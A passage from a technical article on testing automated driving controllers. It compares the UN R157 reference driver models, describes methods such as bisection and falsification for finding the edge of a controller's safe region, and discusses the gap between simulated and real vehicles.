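where Δv is the closing speed in m/s. The rule applies at the moment when the car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The first term is the time that braking at 6 m/s² requires, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for a reaction. In this example the limit is 1.28 seconds, or 14.2 m. If the other car is 1.8 m wide, that corresponds to a starting gap of about 22.7 m.

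The slower controller therefore breaks this rule from 24 m, even though the collision counts as unpreventable under model 1. The rule takes priority because the annex describes the models only as guidance, and the pass and fail criteria for the track tests come from the main text. A tester who sorts a sweep using only model 1 could excuse collisions that the regulation forbids.

The example controller does better than both models, but the comparison makes it look better than it is because, like the SUMO model, it responds the instant the other car starts to move.

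### The charts in the annex

Annex 3 includes the results of a sweep with model 1. For cut-ins, it has a set of charts for each of five ego speeds (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h). The sweep also varies the other car's speed, its sideways speed and the initial separation. The charts show which combinations the driver model can handle, and therefore which ones a lane keeping system should handle.

For the other two scenarios, the annex states that if the ego vehicle follows with a time headway of 2 seconds, model 1 avoids hitting any stationary vehicle that a cut-out reveals and any lead vehicle that brakes at up to 1 g.

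The annex presents the charts as examples for speeds up to 60 km/h, the limit in the regulation's original version. The limit is now 130 km/h, where the margins differ. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g from 60 km/h, model 1 needs a gap of 28.2 m and has 33.3 m, a margin of about 5 m. At 130 km/h it needs 71.7 m and has 72.2 m, a margin of 0.5 m. A tester working at motorway speeds should therefore rerun the model instead of extrapolating from the charts.

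The annex links to the JRC's open-source code for the Fuzzy Safety Model instead of printing charts. The code simulates all three scenarios and classifies each case as preventable or unpreventable, so a tester can apply it to any set of parameters.

### Comparing the models in sweeps

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), the JRC's own comparison, covers four models: the two then in the regulation, one based on RSS, and the Fuzzy Safety Model. The first three either do nothing or brake fully, while the Fuzzy Safety Model imitates a defensive human driver, who often slows down gently to avoid an emergency. In the study, this anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. The JRC also tested how well the models classified real traffic, and judged the Fuzzy Safety Model the most suitable.

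Because of these results, the model was included in the proposal to amend the regulation, to set a higher safety standard for the first automated vehicles. However, the researchers were assessing their own model, and their traffic data came from ordinary motorway driving. Such data can show whether a model brakes unnecessarily, but it is much less useful for judging how the model performs in an emergency.

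In a project with Volvo Cars, Kristiansson ran a sweep of dangerous cases for an automated system meant for motorway traffic jams, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 km/h. For cut-ins, the sweep varied the initial separation, the other car's sideways speed and the difference in forward speed. These took 17, 9 and 20 values, so the full grid had 3,060 runs. A second grid of 30 × 10 × 17 values gave 5,100 cut-out runs. Kristiansson chose the ranges to concentrate on difficult and unavoidable cases.

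In the cut-ins, model 1 crashed more than twice as often as the Fuzzy Safety Model, though this ratio applies only to this set of runs. Most of model 1's crashes happened at close to the ego vehicle's initial speed, so it had barely begun to brake. The Fuzzy Safety Model's impact speeds were more spread out. Kristiansson concluded that the Fuzzy Safety Model is the harder target for an automated system to match.

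Some of the cut-outs tested nothing because the lead vehicle hit the stationary vehicle before it could leave the lane. A reference driver model cannot detect this kind of faulty scenario.

The study of scenario parameters by de Gelder and Op den Camp provides a further comparison. Their four driver models were the two in the annex, one based on RSS, and one that follows the regulation's cut-in rule by braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. In recorded traffic with shortened headways, the numbers of collisions were:

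| Driver model | 3,620 cut-ins | 8,190 cut-outs | 4,820 runs with a braking lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Model 1 | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The largest differences are in the last column, where 27% of the runs with a braking lead vehicle would be unpreventable with model 1 as the standard, compared with 0.3% for the Fuzzy Safety Model. De Gelder and Op den Camp explain that model 1 and the cut-in rule don't account for the lead vehicle's braking, so both start braking too late. Their implementation of model 1 uses a trigger based on time to collision in all three scenarios, whereas the annex starts the driver's reaction when the lead vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s². Testers therefore need to state both the model and the implementation they used.

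The results are closer together for cut-ins, where the Fuzzy Safety Model crashed more often than the cut-in rule. In some of these collisions, the other car drove into the ego vehicle's side. A controller can also avoid a crash and still drive unsafely. When the lead vehicle braked, the time to collision fell below 1 second in 4,819 of the 4,820 runs under the cut-in rule, but in only 32 under the Fuzzy Safety Model.

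De Gelder and Op den Camp show how much the choice of model matters, but not which model is right. They did not aim to measure how closely the models resemble good drivers, and they say that finding a true baseline needs further research.

### Testing the models against real drivers

Olleja and colleagues compared the annex's two models with human drivers in real emergencies. They selected 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own routes over two years. In each one, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked. They reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the study's video, radar and speed data.

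They then removed the driver's response from each recording. From the moment the driver began to slow down, the simulated ego vehicle kept a constant speed until the driver model braked. The other car followed its recorded path throughout. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash that the real driver had avoided.

Model 1 crashed in three of those 24 cases. It never braked in four of the 38, and none of those four ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the real driver 27 times, and its median delay relative to the driver was 0.5 seconds.

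All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. Model 1 waits 1.15 seconds after the car leaves the wandering zone, however urgent the situation is. A car moving sideways at 3 m/s travels 3.45 m in that time, almost a full lane. Real drivers react faster when a situation is more urgent, at least in rear-end conflicts, and Olleja and colleagues think it reasonable to assume the same for cut-ins.

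The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. The JRC's comparison also found that, in ordinary traffic, the model often braked for cars that never left their lane. This is expected from the calculation above, since a very slow drift is enough to trigger the model.

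The selection of cases may have affected the results. SHRP2 identified most of its near-crashes from hard braking or swerving, so drivers who spotted the danger early and slowed gently are probably missing. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35. On the other hand, Olleja and colleagues left out cases with distracted drivers. On balance, they believe the drivers in the sample were average or somewhat worse. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, which makes model 1's delay harder to justify. The sample is also small and includes no cut-outs or braking lead vehicles.

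### What happens when the standard is wrong

A model that reacts too late classifies too many collisions as unpreventable, so a controller can pass even if it crashes where an ordinary driver would not. Model 1 reacts too late in fast cut-ins.

A driver model that reacts too early can classify a collision as preventable when no human driver had a real chance of preventing it. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and then, a second or two later, suddenly cuts in. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes at the first drift, so it has already dropped back when the car cuts in. A careful person might ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the crash.

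For a safety test, the second error is less serious because it only holds the controller to a stricter standard. But a manufacturer could meet that standard by making the vehicle brake for every small movement in the next lane, which would be uncomfortable for passengers and could surprise drivers behind.

Olleja and colleagues suggest checking when a controller brakes as well as whether it crashes. The controller should never crash where a competent and careful driver model does not, and in general it should not brake much earlier or later than the model, though they don't say how large a difference is acceptable. They also recommend adding a measure of urgency to the models, such as the other car's sideways speed. Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), applies this idea by defining a lane change using both sideways speed and position.

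Both models are also limited to braking. Dona, Mattas and colleagues at the JRC (2026) extended one of the regulation's models to let it change lanes as well to avoid a crash. This produced a more demanding standard, especially when the speed difference was large. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the distance needed for braking but only doubles the distance covered during a lane change of a given duration. A lane change also requires a free lane, so a tester would have to add the traffic in the next lane to the parameters.

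Until better models are available, it makes sense to run a sweep with both models. If both avoid a collision that the controller does not, the controller has probably failed. If both crash, the tester can set the run aside and compare impact speeds. If only one crashes, an engineer should examine the case individually, starting with any that the cut-in rule covers.

### Grading the avoidable cases

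Some preventable cases are harder than others. In the earlier example, the Fuzzy Safety Model would avoid a crash from both 22 m and 60 m, but passing at 60 m is very weak evidence of a controller's safety. The regulation requires the approval authority to include "difficult" scenarios in its track tests, meaning those with an imminent risk of a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent.

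Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026), again with JRC involvement, tested whether the Fuzzy Safety Model could grade this difficulty, concentrating on cut-ins. They found that the tests were feasible and that the model sorted preventable cases effectively by difficulty. An authority can run only a limited number of track tests, so this grading helps it choose a varied set.

Grading cases requires a less accurate model than deciding pass or fail. A model that brakes half a second too early in every case puts the line between preventable and unpreventable collisions in the wrong place, but it may still rank the cases in the right order.

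### The current version of the regulation

The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, introduced the higher speed limit and automated lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online record of changes to vehicle regulations, lists four supplements to this series, the latest adopted in June 2025. The driver models do not appear in the supplements' summaries, which cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

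The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a fifth supplement for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the supplement would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they are already approved under UN Regulation No. 185, the new rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers could then have a lane keeping system approved without using Annex 3.

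## Finding the edge of the safe region

The safe region is the set of starting conditions from which a controller passes, and its edge separates them from the conditions that lead to a crash. An evenly spaced sweep puts most of its runs far from that edge. In the small sweep of the example controller, 30 of the 36 runs passed, and most of those passes were predictable. For example, once the run at 10 m/s had passed from 10 m, the runs from 20, 30 and 40 m added almost no information.

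Runs near the edge are also the first to change outcome when the software changes. With the 0.2-second slower response considered earlier, the example controller needs a gap of 22.3 m instead of 18.3 m at 20 m/s. Of the four starting gaps in that sweep, only the 20 m run would change from a pass to a crash.

Some recent scenario generators aim for the edge of the safe region. *AuthSim* (2025) divides the space around the ego vehicle into danger, boundary and safety regions, and steers the other vehicles towards the boundary region. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Yan and Zhang, 2025) lets the tester choose the level of risk, from ordinary traffic to critical situations.

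### Bisection on the starting gap

The simplest search fixes the speeds and the lead vehicle's braking and varies only the starting gap. The tester needs one gap that leads to a crash and one that does not. The next run uses the gap midway between them, and its result shows which half of the interval contains the edge.

At 20 m/s with the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², the sweep had a crash from 10 m and a pass from 20 m. Bisection would continue like this:

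| Run | Starting gap | Result | Edge lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m | Crash | 15 and 20 m |
| 2 | 17.5 m | Crash | 17.5 and 20 m |
| 3 | 18.75 m | Pass | 17.5 and 18.75 m |
| 4 | 18.125 m | Crash | 18.125 and 18.75 m |

After seven runs of bisection, the tester knows the edge to within 8 cm. A grid with 10 cm steps would take 99 runs to cover the same 10 m. The difference grows with the range. For all nine combinations of speed and braking in the sweep, with gaps from 0 to 60 m, bisection takes about 90 runs to locate every edge to within 10 cm, while a grid takes about 5,400.

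The method also works on other quantities. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) applies it to lane keeping. It makes a starting state harder in steps, then bisects the sequence to find two neighbouring states, one that the driving model handles and one where it fails. The bisection relies on the states being in order of difficulty.

### When a longer gap is not safer

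Bisection assumes a single edge, with crashes below it and passes above. A controller with two braking modes can have more than one. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² if the starting gap is under 30 m and at a comfortable 3 m/s² otherwise, and keeps to that rate until it stops. At 20 m/s, behind a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s², the first mode needs a starting gap of 18.3 m and the second needs 51.7 m. The controller therefore passes between 18.3 and 30 m, crashes between 30 and 51.7 m, and passes again beyond that.

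Bisecting from 10 and 60 m finds the edge at 51.7 m, but a tester who starts from 1 and 55 m will find it at 18.3 m and wrongly conclude that every longer gap is safe. The tester can quickly check for this error with a few extra runs beyond the supposed edge. Here, five random gaps between 18.3 and 60 m would include at least one crash about 97% of the time.

Perception can have a similar effect. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a car approaching an obstacle at 11 m/s. The car tries to detect the obstacle only once per second, and is less likely to succeed from further away. Its chance of avoiding a collision is 31.5% from 13 m but 29.6% from 14 m, because the extra metre makes the first attempt less likely to succeed.

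In another example from Cleaveland and colleagues, a car 20 m from the obstacle is safer at 9 m/s than at 8 m/s. The faster car gets close enough to trigger hard braking one step earlier, which raises the chance of stopping in time from 34% to 50%. They also checked 17 pairs of neighbouring states in a small braking model. In 15 pairs, the state that should have been safer was always at least as safe as the other. They attribute the two exceptions to points where the controller switches its braking.

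The problem also occurs in complete driving systems. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* put eight open systems through merges, lane changes and junctions, varying the distances to an approaching car and to a stationary vehicle ahead. Five of the eight passed some tests but failed easier ones, in which the other vehicles were further away. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in the situations where they occurred. The five were Apollo, which has separate modules, and all four of the systems that use a single neural network from sensors to driving.

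The work becomes much easier if engineers can show that the system is monotone, meaning that a larger starting state always leads to larger later states. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) considers monotone systems that become dangerous when certain quantities grow too large. Such a system is safe exactly when a monotone safety certificate exists, so engineers can limit their search to monotone certificates.

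### A sweep as a test of a region

With three or more parameters, the edge is a surface rather than a single distance. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) treats a sweep as a test of whether a region of states is forward-invariant, meaning a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves. For car following, each state consists of the ego vehicle's speed, the lead vehicle's speed and the gap between them.

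A single run that leaves the region disproves the claim that the controller keeps the car inside it. Weng and colleagues calculate how many runs must stay inside to support the claim, first for starting states on a grid and then for random ones.

The tester covers the region with boxes and starts one run from the centre of each. Each box extends a distance δ either side of its centre, so its sides are 2δ long. Covering a region of volume V with n state variables takes at least V/(2δ)ⁿ runs.

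Their main simulation experiment covered speeds from 0 to 16 m/s for both vehicles and gaps from 5.5 to 60 m. The volume is 16 × 16 × 54.5 = 13,952, in mixed units. Another example added a vehicle behind, which made five variables, with speeds up to 6 m/s and gaps from 5 to 25 m. The formula gives these minimum numbers of runs:

| δ (in m/s and m) | Two vehicles, three variables | Three vehicles, five variables |
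|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,744 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 13,952 | 86,400 |
| 0.25 | 111,616 | 2,764,800 |

The formula applies only if the same start always produces the same run. If the lead vehicle's behaviour varies, one run per box is not enough.

A grid with no failures at the box centres also doesn't prove that the points between them are safe. Suppose a box with δ = 1 is centred on 20 m/s for both vehicles, and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst corner of the box, the ego vehicle travels at 21 m/s, the lead vehicle travels at 19 m/s, and the initial gap is 1 m shorter. For the example controller, these changes reduce the final gap by about 7.4 m. If the run from the centre ends with a 5 m gap, the run from that corner ends in a crash.

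To extend the result to the whole box, the tester needs a limit on how much the outcome can change within it. An engineer can calculate this limit for the example controller, but not for software whose workings are unknown.

**Random starts.** The tester draws starts at random from the region and runs each one. If more than a share ε of all starts fail, the probability that N runs miss every failure is less than (1 − ε)^N. To keep that probability at or below β, the tester needs

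N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01 (99% confidence), this gives 4,603 runs. The same calculation gave 44 runs for the faulty speed band. Again, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of variables, which is a great advantage over the grid.

The 99% refers to the reliability of the method. If more than 0.1% of starts fail, fewer than one in a hundred such samples will be free of failures. A sample without failures does not rule out failures elsewhere or show where they might be.

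The 0.1% is also a share of the distribution from which the tester drew the starts. If every state in the two-vehicle region was equally likely, 0.1% of the region is a volume of about 14. The controller could then crash from every state in a block spanning 2 m/s in each speed and almost 3.5 m in the gap, and the claim would still be true. In dense traffic, where cars follow closely at similar speeds, several per cent of real driving might fall inside that block. The bound would apply to real traffic only if the tester drew the starts from real traffic, but then few runs would test rare, dangerous starts.

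Weng and colleagues define an "almost" forward-invariant region by the share of its states from which the vehicle leaves in a single step. Because this share isn't zero, we can't use induction to show that the vehicle stays inside, as we can for a truly invariant region. A vehicle can start among the 99.9% of good states and move into the 0.1% of bad ones a moment later. A tester can avoid this problem by counting a start as failed if the vehicle leaves the region at any time during a complete run. The bound then covers whole runs, but only of the length tested.

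### Pruning and exploring

Weng and colleagues show that several obvious ways to find an unknown safe region can fail. Guessing regions and testing each one does not improve with more runs. Deleting the whole box around every failed start can permanently remove safe states. Growing a region outwards from one safe start works, but misses any other safe region not connected to it.

Their final algorithm combines deletion with growth:

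1. Cover the full range of states with large boxes and put their centres on a list of candidates.
2. Pick a candidate at random and run the simulation from it.
3. If the run leaves the permitted range, for example because the gap becomes too short, record the start as a failure. Remove it from the list, along with any candidates linked to it by earlier runs.
4. If the run reaches a state that no box covers, and no recorded failure is nearby, add that state to the list and link it to the start.
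5. When enough runs in a row have changed nothing, shrink the boxes, cover the remaining region again and repeat.

Weng and colleagues prove that the result approaches the union of all the safe regions as the number of runs tends to infinity, if the first boxes are small enough. In practice, the search stops when the boxes reach a chosen size and enough consecutive runs leave the region unchanged.

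Two shortcuts reduce the amount of simulation needed. The first is to test only states near the boundary of the region, since a vehicle can't leave without passing through them. At speeds up to 16 m/s, the gap can shrink by at most 1.6 m in a tenth of a second, so a one-step test needs to start only from states within 1.6 m of the shortest permitted gap. The second is to test only the lead vehicle's most dangerous action, which for car following is assumed to be its hardest braking. In a synthetic example, testing random accelerations between −5 and 3 m/s² instead took five times as many samples to produce the same region.

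The first shortcut assumes that a car placed at a given speed and distance behaves like one that drove into that state. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found this was false for braking in seven of its eight systems. When Apollo started at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26.0 m more to stop than when it had slowed to 27.5 m/s from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m. The software's response can depend on recent history, which speeds and distances don't capture.

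The second shortcut can also fail, because the hardest braking is not always the most dangerous. For example, the regulation's driver model 1 starts to react when the lead vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s², so braking just below that threshold could be more dangerous than braking just above it.

### Results in CARLA

Weng and colleagues tried the algorithm on two driving agents in CARLA, one "aggressive" and one "cautious". They shrank δ from 2.5 to 1 and set ε to 0.01 with 90% confidence, which requires 230 clean runs in a row. The search took 1,070 seconds of simulation for the aggressive agent and 1,720 seconds for the cautious one. For both agents, the required gap grew as the ego vehicle's speed rose or the lead vehicle's speed fell. The cautious agent's safe region contained all of the aggressive agent's.

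This gives a clear ranking quickly, but the 90% is probably too high. That figure applies to a region that the tester fixes before drawing the sample. Here the region changed and the count restarted after each failure, so the search had many chances to reach 230 samples in a row without a failure by luck. A fresh random sample from the finished region would give a more reliable figure.

The volume of a safe region is a less reliable way to compare controllers. In the synthetic example with two vehicles, a controller that always braked at 10 m/s² had a safe region of 26,734, compared with 19,793 for a standard car-following model. With a third vehicle behind, the braking controller had the smaller region, at 2,099 compared with 2,178. Hard braking protected the ego vehicle from the car in front but made a collision with the car behind more likely.

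Weng and colleagues also compared the safe regions in the two-vehicle example with Euro NCAP's standard tests of automatic emergency braking. The tests fell well inside those regions. The controller that brakes at 10 m/s² from the first moment, for example, can stop from 50 km/h in less than 10 m. Each test fixes the speeds, the gap and the lead vehicle's behaviour in advance, so it follows a single path through the three-dimensional region. Passing shows that the controller works in that situation, but does not locate the edge of the region. For a real car with a slower response, the safe region would be smaller and the same tests would be closer to its edge.

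### Predicting the outcome of untested runs

The algorithm above uses each run mainly to keep or remove points. A surrogate model gets more information from the same runs by learning to predict the result, such as the smallest gap, from the starting conditions. The tester can then query the model thousands of times with less computation than a few simulations need.

A statistical model of earlier results can help choose which scenario to simulate next. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes a search for the collision boundary of an adaptive cruise controller in cut-ins. The search uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to predict the probability of a collision for each combination of parameters. Among the combinations with a predicted probability close to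 50%, it simulates those where the prediction is most uncertain, so each result improves the prediction near the boundary.

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) searches for regions of critical cut-ins, each described by the gap and its rate of change. It runs an optimiser from several starting points to find local critical cases, then checks their neighbours, working outwards until the cases are no longer critical. Its score also favours cases close to those common in real driving.

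A surrogate can also support a safety claim if its errors are small enough. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 simulated runs and added 50 more in each of ten rounds, including cases where the network predicted its largest and smallest distances. They measured the largest error, λ, between the predicted and simulated distances. If the predicted distance minus λ is above the safety threshold everywhere, the simulated system is probably safe.

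To show that the error exceeds λ in at most a share ε of cases, with confidence 1 − η, the method needs

K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 1)

sampled runs. With their values of ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, K is 1,582. They verified three of ten cases as safe, one with an emergency stop and two with a pedestrian walking ahead.

The other emergency-braking case failed because of the network's error. In the counterexample, the network predicted a smallest distance of about 5.5 m, but λ was 6.9 m. The calculation therefore could not rule out a collision, but this kind of failure is not evidence that one would happen.

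The successful cases also need careful interpretation. In one of the pedestrian cases, λ fell from 13.4 to 0.7 m after Li and colleagues discarded a run in which the car halted for no reason and retrained the network, so the resulting guarantee does not account for that fault. Their maps of safe and unsafe cells also use the network's predictions without subtracting λ. In the cut-in case they mapped, λ was 0.4 m, four times the 0.1 m safety threshold, so a cell marked safe could still contain a collision.

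A tester who wants only a yes or no doesn't need a surrogate. This method succeeds only if every sampled run passes, and the simpler formula for random starts then gives the same 99% guarantee at the same confidence from 688 passing runs. A surrogate is worth building when the answer is no, because it shows which combinations are likely to cause failures.

### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for parameter values that make the controller break a requirement. The search usually starts with a few runs, scores each by its margin of safety, and changes the parameters to lower the next score. One negative score disproves the claim that the controller always meets the requirement.

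An unrestricted search can find failures by starting runs in states where a collision is unavoidable. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, avoid this by first calculating a controlled invariant set, which contains states from which at least one controller could stay safe for ever, whatever the lead vehicle does within its limits. They then start runs on the boundary of the set, where staying safe is hard but possible, so any failure is due to the controller and not the starting state.

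The tests covered simple cruise controllers and an early version of Comma AI's open-source driving software, connected to a simplified vehicle model. The controllers had to keep a time headway of at least 1.7 seconds and a gap of at least 4 m. The car never crashed under Comma AI's software. But when the lead vehicle braked as hard as the model allowed, which was only about 1 m/s², the gap fell below 4 m in 43% of runs that started on the boundary of the safe region and 29% of runs that started inside it.

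Some of the simpler controllers did worse from the easier starts inside the safe region than from its boundary. One crashed in 40% of runs from inside the region, compared with 29% from the boundary. Chou, Sahin and colleagues explain that a longer gap let the controller speed up towards its target of 20 m/s, so it reached the slower lead vehicle at a higher speed. Starting runs at the boundary is a good way to find failures that happen in the first few moments, but a crash that builds up slowly may begin well inside the safe region.

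Comma AI's software broke the headway rule in 56% of boundary runs when the lead vehicle moved towards a set speed, but in only 39% when it braked as hard as possible, so the lead vehicle's hardest braking wasn't always the worst case.

Another way to exclude unfair failures is to judge the ego vehicle by its own conduct, as RSS does. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, checked 1,000 random motorway runs against RSS and against a plain rule against getting too close to another vehicle. Of these, 594 broke the plain rule and 229 broke RSS. They dismissed the 384 runs that broke only the plain rule as "meaningless", while another 19 broke only RSS.

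Hekmatnejad and colleagues' RSS settings make that filter unreliable. They assumed the ego vehicle would brake at 4 m/s² or more and the lead vehicle at no more than 2.5 m/s². Comparing stopping points can miss a collision when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle. With their other settings and both vehicles at 20 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. Some of the 384 excused runs may therefore have been real failures. They say they chose the values for demonstration and that these may not be realistic.

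A search guided by the RSS score found 58 violations in 350 runs (about 17%), which is below the 23% from random sampling. A search guided by the plain distance rule found 594 RSS violations in 1,000 runs (about 59%). The experiment supports using RSS to sort failures more than using it to find them.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* applies the idea of hard but survivable starting conditions to junctions. It uses the ego vehicle's acceleration and braking to calculate how close an approaching car and a stationary vehicle ahead can be while still leaving room to cross. It then tests around those distances, where the correct decision changes from waiting to going. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight systems made unsafe decisions near this change in 48% to 72% of the test cases. The systems often overestimated their ability to cross before the other car arrived.

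These percentages are high because the tests concentrate on the edge, so they are not estimates of how often the systems would crash in traffic. The number of failures also does not equal the number of faults. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites an analysis of DoppelTest, a scenario generator that produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios. Four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in details that should not have affected the ego vehicle's driving.

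### When the search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that one method did not find a violation within a set number of simulations. Chou, Sahin and colleagues compared their approach with S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, which they ran 100 times on Comma AI's software with up to 100 simulations each time. S-TaLiRo found a violation in 68 of the 100 attempts, so a tester who made only one attempt would have had about a one in three chance of finding none.

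A search that finds no failures also provides less statistical evidence than a random sample of the same size that finds none. If 100 independent random starts all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of starts fail. This bound does not apply to 100 runs chosen by an optimiser, because each choice depends on earlier results. The optimiser can use all its runs in one corner of the parameter space while failures remain in another. After a search finds no failures, the tester can draw a separate random sample and apply the bound to that.

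## Whether simulated results hold for the real vehicle

A random sample without failures gives an upper bound on the simulated car's failure rate. The real car has different brakes, tyres and sensors, and it shares the road with people instead of scripted vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* describes two ways in which a simulator can mislead a tester. If driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, tests miss real failures and create "false confidence", which can put an unsafe car on the road. The simulator can also produce "false alarms", which waste engineers' time on failures that do not recur on the road.

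### How far an error moves the edge

The example controller needs a gap of 18.3 m at 20 m/s when the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². The simulated car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the figure is right for the real car only if it does the same. The table shows the gap the real car needs if its response time or braking differs from the simulation.

| Real car compared with the simulated car | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Gap needed at 30 m/s |
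|---|---|---|
| No difference | 18.3 m | 33.8 m |
| Responds 0.2 s later | 22.3 m | 39.8 m |
| Brakes 1 m/s² less hard | 25.0 m | 48.8 m |
| Both of these | 29.0 m | 54.8 m |
| Responds 0.2 s sooner | 14.3 m | 27.8 m |
| Brakes 1 m/s² harder | 13.6 m | 23.0 m |

An error in the delay changes the stopping distance by the distance the car travels in that time, so its effect grows in proportion to speed. The effect of a braking error grows with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² instead of the expected 6 m/s² needs an extra 1.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, 6.7 m from 20 m/s and 15 m from 30 m/s.

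In the small sweep, the controller passed 30 of 36 runs. If the real car responded 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one and braked 1 m/s² less hard, it would crash in six of those 30. One of the six is the run at 30 m/s with a 40 m separation, the only run the controller passed at that speed when the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s².

When tyre grip limits braking, an error of only 0.1 in the friction coefficient changes the deceleration by about 1 m/s². A tester could easily make that error by measuring the car on new tyres. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) distinguishes abstract vehicle models, such as Simulink models, from rigid-body and soft-body simulations. It uses soft-body simulation, in which the vehicle's parts can deform, because this suits safety-critical scenarios better. However, a more detailed model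 requires more measurements, and it still gives the wrong gap if the friction coefficient is wrong.

A simple simulator applies the requested braking at the next time step, but real brakes take time to build up force. If the deceleration rises steadily from zero to 6 m/s² over 0.4 seconds, a car braking from 20 m/s travels 4 m further than it would if the brakes acted at once. Leaving out this build-up has the same effect as underestimating the response time by 0.2 seconds.

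**Sensing.** A simulated controller that receives the lead vehicle's true position and speed has no detection delay. If the real perception software takes three more camera frames to confirm that the lead vehicle is braking, the delay at ten frames per second is 0.3 s, which adds 6 m to the required gap at 20 m/s. Simulated sensor data can include this delay, but a neural network may detect a rendered car sooner or later than a real one. Of the 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 84 concern perception alone and 21 concern actuation alone, and the actuation studies are the relevant group for a sweep that leaves out the sensors.

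**Other drivers.** Scripted vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. This matters little when the scripted vehicle is a braking lead vehicle, since its driver would be looking ahead, but it can distort the results of other tests. Suppose a scripted car follows 25 m behind the ego vehicle, with both travelling at 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the scripted car holds its speed, they collide 2.9 seconds later. A driver who responded within a second and braked equally hard would have stopped with 5 m to spare, so the collision is a false alarm. Simulated traffic that always makes way causes the opposite error, because a controller that forces its way into gaps will pass. Some studies therefore calibrate traffic models against real traffic, or train simulated drivers on recordings so that they respond to the ego vehicle.

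### Runs that differ when repeated

Running a concrete scenario twice with the same settings can give different results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including the physics engine, floating-point rounding, the order in which the computer schedules events, variation in the running time of neural networks, and delays in messages between software components.

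*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* found significant variation in CARLA between tests with the same initial conditions and sequence of events. It proposes looking for "domains of permissible variance", the conditions in which a particular simulator set-up varies little enough for the purpose.

The driving software can also make results hard to reproduce. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo in the SVL simulator and found that many failures were not completely reproducible, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive as the number of tests grew, so the last runs in a long sweep may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to their settings. Running the settings in random order and repeating a few early runs at the end would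 show whether this has happened.

Variation between runs turns the edge of the safe region into a band. If the example controller's response time varies by 0.05 seconds either way, the gap it needs at 20 m/s varies from 17.3 to 19.3 m. Within that band, the same starting conditions sometimes lead to a crash and sometimes don't. Using bisection to locate the edge to within 8 cm then makes no sense, and a single chance pass can make the search discard the half of the range that contains the crashes.

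The way to catch intermittent failures near the edge of the safe region is to run each start many times and record how often it fails. If a start leads to a crash one time in five, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time, and 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

A deterministic simulator makes faults easier to find and fix, but the timing of the real car's software varies, so it is better to sweep the response time from 0.45 to 0.55 seconds than to hold it at one value.

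### Seven simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated cases with a real car. In each case, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, pausing partway. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing, and how long the pause lasted. The Apollo driving software controlled the car in the simulator and on the track. The simulated junction was a detailed copy of the real one, built from laser scans and photographs. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

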